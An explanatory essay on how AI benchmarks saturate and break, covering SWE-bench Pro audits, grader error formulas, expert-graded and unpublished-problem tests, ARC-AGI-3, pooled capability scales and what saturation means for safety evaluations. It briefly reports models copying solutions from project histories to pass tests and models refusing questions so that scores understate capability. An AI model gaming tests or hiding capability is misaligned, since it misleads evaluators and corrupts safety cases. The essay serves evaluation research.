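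The exam has no human baseline. Specialists wrote the questions, but no group of people appears to have taken all of it. Judging by the chemistry and biology reviews, new specialists in each field who took it would probably disagree with a good part of the answer key.

### Larger coding tasks

SWE-bench Pro comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages and requires larger code changes than SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, all in Python. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, then withdrew the recommendation less than five months later.

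By then, scores on the test had little room left to rise. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is a gain of 2.6 in log-odds, compared with 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified in the year from August 2024.

OpenAI also found that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. AI agents with access to each project then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five software engineers reviewed all 286. The agents and researcher counted 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers counted 249 (34.1%).

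As on SWE-bench Verified, some faults make correct patches fail and others let incomplete ones pass. The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete patches pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Subtracting these from the 34.1% of tasks with faults leaves about 25% where a correct patch may fail. If no model could pass those tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 75%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 37 of them.

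OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for faults in SWE-bench Pro, where its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, behind several of Anthropic's models. It published the audit on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, and released its next model the day after. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had given up on the test even earlier because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

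An audit from May 2026 had suggested the same thing. Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, drew 30 tasks at random from its own test and 30 from SWE-bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-bench Pro's graders accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's.

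Error rates like these squeeze the scale at both ends. If a model truly solves a share *a* of the tasks, its expected score is

score = 0.76 × a + 0.085 × (1 − a)

A perfect model would score 76%, and a model that solved nothing would score 8.5%. Two models that truly solve 50% and 70% of tasks would score about 42% and 56%, which shrinks the gap between them by about a third. The 76% is close to the 75% that follows from OpenAI's audit, although neither company is a neutral judge.

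A single correction can't fix every model's score. Running the formula backwards turns GPT-5.5's 58.6% into a true rate of 74%, but it turns Mythos 5's 80.3% into an impossible 106%, so the graders can't have been rejecting a quarter of Mythos 5's correct patches. Either Datacurve's judge was too lenient, or stronger models more often match the details that the tests require, through inference or memorization.

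Larger tasks also cost more to run and give the scaffold more room to affect scores. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes running 731 separate software environments that take up 2.3 terabytes, with up to 100 minutes per task. In CAIS's bare command-line scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%. The order is reversed in the developers' own reports, with 53.4% for Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for GPT-5.4.

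Developers have since moved on to newer coding tests. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) highlights results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, FrontierCode and CursorBench. At least one of these is also saturating quickly. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5 scored 10.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its direct successor scored 70.6%.

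### Expert graders and unpublished problems

Automated tests can check only what someone has thought to program. OpenAI's GDPval uses human graders instead. Models produce documents, spreadsheets and other office work. Professionals in the relevant occupation then compare each piece with a human professional's version, without knowing which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties.

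On this scale, 100% doesn't mean human level. If a model's work is exactly as good as the professionals', it wins as often as it loses. With a share *t* of ties, it then scores

t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2

A model whose work is as good as professionals' would win or tie 50% of comparisons if there were no ties, and 60% if 20% were ties. BestHub's *GPT-5.5 Launches Overnight, Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Key Programming Benchmarks* lists win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Unless ties were very common, graders preferred both models' work to the professionals' more often than the reverse.

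That score is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's 6.3% on the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But those projects are longer, and many involve design or video, so both scores may be accurate for the work they cover. Expert grading avoids the problem of over-strict tests, but it doesn't make a set of tasks representative. It is also slow and expensive, because each new model needs new comparisons. Two experts may also disagree about which spreadsheet is better.

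Physicists have tried another approach, using problems with unpublished answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 such problems from 32 contributors. Each problem had to relate to current research and have a solution that was easy to check but hard to guess. Most contributors changed a calculation from one of their recent papers so that the old answer no longer applied.

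One problem starts from a published calculation about black holes in a five-dimensional model universe and requires the equivalent result in four dimensions. A solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations, and write a program that solves them without breaking down at the end points. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to solve it. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.

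Chandra and colleagues supplied numerical values for the quantities in each problem and graded the final number, to avoid arguments about whether two formulas are the same. They ran five models once each, with and without web access.

| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
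| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct answers cost $116, or less than $3 per problem. At first the model appeared to have gotten several more problems wrong. When Chandra and colleagues took those problems back to the experts who had contributed them, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected answers matched the model's.

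Strong models have become useful for checking answer keys. But if testers check only the answers a leading model gets "wrong", they bias the results in its favor, because corrections can only raise its score. They would also miss any mistake that the model and the expert both made. Checking some of the agreed answers as well would guard against this, but would take more expert time.

Unpublished problems reduce the risk of leaked answers, though Chandra and colleagues couldn't rule out leaks because some contributors had used AI tools while solving their problems. A test of unpublished problems can still saturate quickly, and the best model got a nearly perfect score on this one the day it came out. With 50 problems, a score of 98% is compatible with a true rate from about 90% to 99.6%, so the test can't show whether the next model is better, though it still separates weaker models well.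 The problems are now public, so later scores will be harder to trust.

The problems weren't tested on humans either. No physicist attempted all 50, and the claim that a world expert could solve a typical one in a day or less is an estimate. GPT-6 Astra clearly has more breadth than any individual, since most physicists could attempt only a fraction of the problems. It is less certain that it makes fewer errors than a specialist within one field, although the mistakes in the experts' own solutions suggest that it may.

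Chandra and colleagues kept problems that models could solve because they wanted a fair sample of real calculations. Humanity's Last Exam removed such problems and ended up with more faulty questions. A designer has to choose between a test that represents the work but may already be saturated when it is released, and one that starts out difficult partly because it contains more faulty questions.

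Tests built from open problems avoid leaked answers and wrong answer keys, since nobody knows the answers. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) uses 82 such problems, 46 from mathematics and 36 from physics, which had been open for between about a year and more than 280 years. The human baseline starts at zero by definition. The difficulty is in grading, because someone has to judge whether a long new argument is correct. *OpenProblemBench* uses GLM-5.3 as the grader, which is also one of the seven models being tested. Computer-checked proofs would be a much safer way to grade the mathematics problems.

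### Human testing from the start

ARC-AGI-3 had a human baseline from the start, whereas the one for SWE-bench Verified had to be reconstructed afterwards. The test consists of interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that humans could solve all of the games, while the leading models scored under 1%.

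If some people can solve each task in a test, the tasks are fair and possible, but a typical person may not solve all of them. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists human scores for the first version of ARC-AGI, where average online workers got 77% and a panel got 98%. The panel got credit for a task if at least two members had solved part of it within two tries.

The large gap between people and models closed within months. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the summer and the next best model scored 7.8%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the result, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

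The two scores can both be correct despite the 30-point difference. As with scaffolds, the standard setup is better for comparing models, while the adapted one better shows what a model can do with suitable help, which matters more for safety. Anyone reporting that "AI has solved ARC-AGI-3" needs to say which setup they mean, particularly since Fable 5.2 leads on the standard one.

Testing people first sets the human baseline and proves that the tasks are possible. But tasks that ordinary people can do without training won't show whether a model has reached the level of a virologist or a software engineer. Tasks that could show this would have to be tested on experts, who are harder to find and much more expensive.

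### One scale for many tests

If individual tests fill up within months, researchers can instead combine them on one scale. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. The method comes from a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, known as the "Rosetta Stone", and gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D*:

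expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is the one METR uses to calculate time horizons, and α measures how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer fits all the values at once to the available scores. Two models that have never taken the same test can then be compared through other models that share a test with each.

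On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 1.5, raising a model's capability from 2 to 2.5 lifts its score from 50% to 68%, but raising it from 4 to 4.5 lifts the score only from 95% to 98%. Near the top, the capability estimate has the same weakness as log-odds, so the index, like other measures, needs a steady supply of hard new tests.

Epoch AI adjusts the scores before fitting them. On multiple-choice tests, it rescales scores so that blind guessing earns zero. Where it knows how many of a test's items are faulty, it rescales scores so that the highest possible score is 100%. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its main tiers, so a raw score of 40% becomes 40/57, or about 70%. Epoch AI also takes each model's best result across different settings, so the index reflects a model's best performance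 more than its usual performance.

A capability score of 2.54 has no obvious meaning, so in 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to an earlier version of the database. It treated each group as a model and fitted the group's capability from published human baselines.

| Group | Capability | Human scores listed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU, ScienceQA, TriviaQA |
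| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, MATH, OSWorld |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond (twice), MMLU |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath, PRBench Finance |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench, MATH |

Claude 3 Opus ranked just above the skilled generalists, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with the domain experts. GPT-5, then the strongest model in the database, was at 2.81, between the experts and the committee. The Policy Lab projected that models would reach the top performers by October 2027, with a 95% range from May 2027 to March 2028.

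The scores in the right-hand column give very weak support for such precise numbers. Two of the three expert scores come from GPQA Diamond, whose two baselines differ by 11.5 points. The third, for the general-knowledge test MMLU, was estimated by the test's creators, not measured. On PRBench Finance, the committee's "score" is the rate at which experts agreed with each other. The top performers are essentially two people, the best player of a game about recognising places from photographs and the mathematics gold medallist who got 90% on MATH. The 95% range reflects uncertainty in the models' trend, so it doesn't account for these problems with the human scores.

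Uneven abilities are a deeper problem, because ranking tasks on a single axis of difficulty works only if whoever can do a hard task can also do an easier one. That is mostly true of people. A person who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about where an object is, but models that can solve the chemistry problem have often failed the common-sense question.

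When the Policy Lab included all 38 benchmarks, the average human ranked above the domain experts. Most of the average humans' scores came from common-sense tests, which were rated very difficult based on model scores, while the experts had taken mainly science tests. The Policy Lab left out eight benchmarks to get the table's more sensible order, with experts above average humans. That is reasonable if the scale is only meant to cover technical and scientific tests, but it means the order isn't evidence that the method works for people.

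A pooled scale therefore remains useful after any single test saturates and tracks the general trend well, but it is a much weaker human baseline. Giving the same groups of people a wide range of tests, including easy ones for the experts and hard ones for everyone else, would improve that baseline more than a better formula would.

### What saturation does to safety decisions

AI developers also use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. A low score can be reassuring, because a model that fails most of the basic questions on a sound test of laboratory virology is unlikely to be much help to someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. But a high score doesn't show that the model could give that help, since someone can answer written questions well and still be unable to carry out a project.

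An example with invented numbers shows what happens as a test saturates. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before testing, that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability has a 95% chance of scoring above a threshold. Early models without it have only a 10% chance, but later ones have a 90% chance because they are better at the written questions.

| | Chance of the ability after a low score | Chance of the ability after a high score |
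|---|---|---|
| Before testing: 20% | | |
| New test | 1.4% | 70% |
| Saturated test | 11% | 21% |

A low score on the new test almost rules the ability out, and a high score is a serious warning. Nearly every new model will score high on the saturated test, but that raises the estimated chance that the model has the ability only from 20% to 21%, so it is little evidence of either safety or danger.

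The reassurance from a low score also depends on the test being sound. Suppose faulty grading, a poor scaffold or refusals made a capable model score low 40% of the time. Even on the new test, a low score would then leave a 10% chance that the model has the ability, about seven times as high as before. Faulty grading and refusals both occur in practice. SWE-bench Pro's graders rejected 24% of correct patches in Datacurve's audit, and Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI says it audits tests partly because faulty ones can distort safety cases (the written arguments that a model is safe enough to release) and its decisions under its Preparedness Framework.

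Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 relies on several other kinds of evidence. On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known weapons but not with new ones, because it still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. In effect, Anthropic looks for something that a dangerous project would need and the model still can't do.

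This approach works even after many tests have saturated, as long as at least one important weakness remains. It becomes less convincing if a developer picks the weakness after seeing the results, since a model will nearly always do something badly. The argument would be stronger if the developer named the essential steps beforehand.

Anthropic also tests versions of a model with less safety training, because a low score might otherwise show only that the model refused the task. It used such a version to measure how well Opus 5.5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign.

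In assessing Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic relied partly on its judgment that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already assessed. This comparison saves work, but a mistake about Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5. A model can also be better at the specific capability that matters for risk without being more capable overall.

A company can directly measure whether AI is speeding up AI research. In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. This evidence can't saturate, but it may arrive late, because a company sees the acceleration only once it is happening. By November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, a judgment it based more on what it expected from future models than on what it had observed from current ones.

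Anthropic also brought in outside evaluators, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and a company called Frontier Design. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten working days and used five difficult tasks. It wanted to find out whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

One of METR's tasks was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Such a task has no maximum score, so a better model can always improve the result, and results can be compared with human records. METR's independence was limited because Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR also didn't check whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

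### A specification for a new test

The following design is for a test of fixing bugs in unfamiliar software. The numbers are illustrative but large enough to support a claim about human-level performance.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 bugs in private code from companies, at most 25 per codebase. Engineers write the descriptions and hidden tests specially for the benchmark. |
| Private share | 100 tasks are public examples, 300 are private and produce the score, and 100 stay sealed in reserve. |
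| Human sample | 50 professional engineers, new to the codebases and not involved in writing the tasks, attempt eight tasks each. They cover a random 200 of the 300 private tasks, with two people per task. |
| Conditions | People and models get the same description, code and offline documentation, and submit one patch. People have four hours and no AI help. Models have a published token limit. |
| Scaffold | Every model runs in the same simple scaffold. Scores from other scaffolds appear in a separate column. |
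| Item audit | Two engineers look for faults in each task before seeing anyone's results. Nobody removes a task because people or models failed it. |
| Error bars | Each model runs five times. The testers publish results for every task and count the differences between engineers in the human error. |
| Retirement | The testers announce the rules for retiring the test before the first model takes it. |

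Suppose two engineers attempt each of 200 tasks. If the average attempt takes two hours and engineers earn $100 an hour, the 400 attempts cost $80,000. If 80% of the attempts succeed, the standard error of that baseline is between 2.0 and 2.8 points, depending on how often the two engineers on a task get the same result. A model that scores 90% on the same tasks has a standard error of 2.1 points. The model would need to lead by about 6 or 7 points before anyone could say it had passed the average engineer. Differences between engineers would raise that threshold somewhat.

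The testers should publish each engineer's score, the average score, and the share of tasks solved by at least one of the two engineers who tried them. Readers can then see whether a model has outscored the typical engineer, the best engineer, or a pair of engineers when only the better patch counts.

The item audit should also include a check of the grading. Reviewers could examine 150 patches that the hidden tests rejected, without knowing who or what wrote them. If none is correct, the true share of wrong rejections is below 2% with 95% confidence. Reviewers should also check 150 accepted patches, because faults that raise scores are easier to miss.

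To detect leaks, the testers run the leading model on both the private and the sealed tasks once a year. At scores near 90%, a drop of about 7 points from the private set to the sealed set would be statistically significant. A smaller leak could go unnoticed because the testers keep only 100 tasks in reserve. Developers whose models run on their own computers would also have to agree not to store the private tasks.

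The benchmark should be retired when the best score is within two standard errors of the attainable ceiling. If reviewers can't agree on the correct behaviour for nine of the 300 private tasks, the ceiling is 97%, and the benchmark should be retired once a model solves 283 tasks, or about 94%. Tied scores alone aren't enough reason to retire it, because SWE-bench Verified looked saturated in March 2026 and the record then rose by 13 points. If there is a significant drop on the sealed tasks, the private set should be retired immediately, whatever the scores.

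A test of a dangerous ability needs an earlier cut-off. Before testing any models, the developer should write down the score below which it will treat the ability as absent. Once a model passes that cut-off, the developer should stop using the test as reassurance, and a replacement should be ready. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by about 7 points a month. At that pace, a team that needs six months to build the next test should start while the best model is still more than 40 points below the cut-off.
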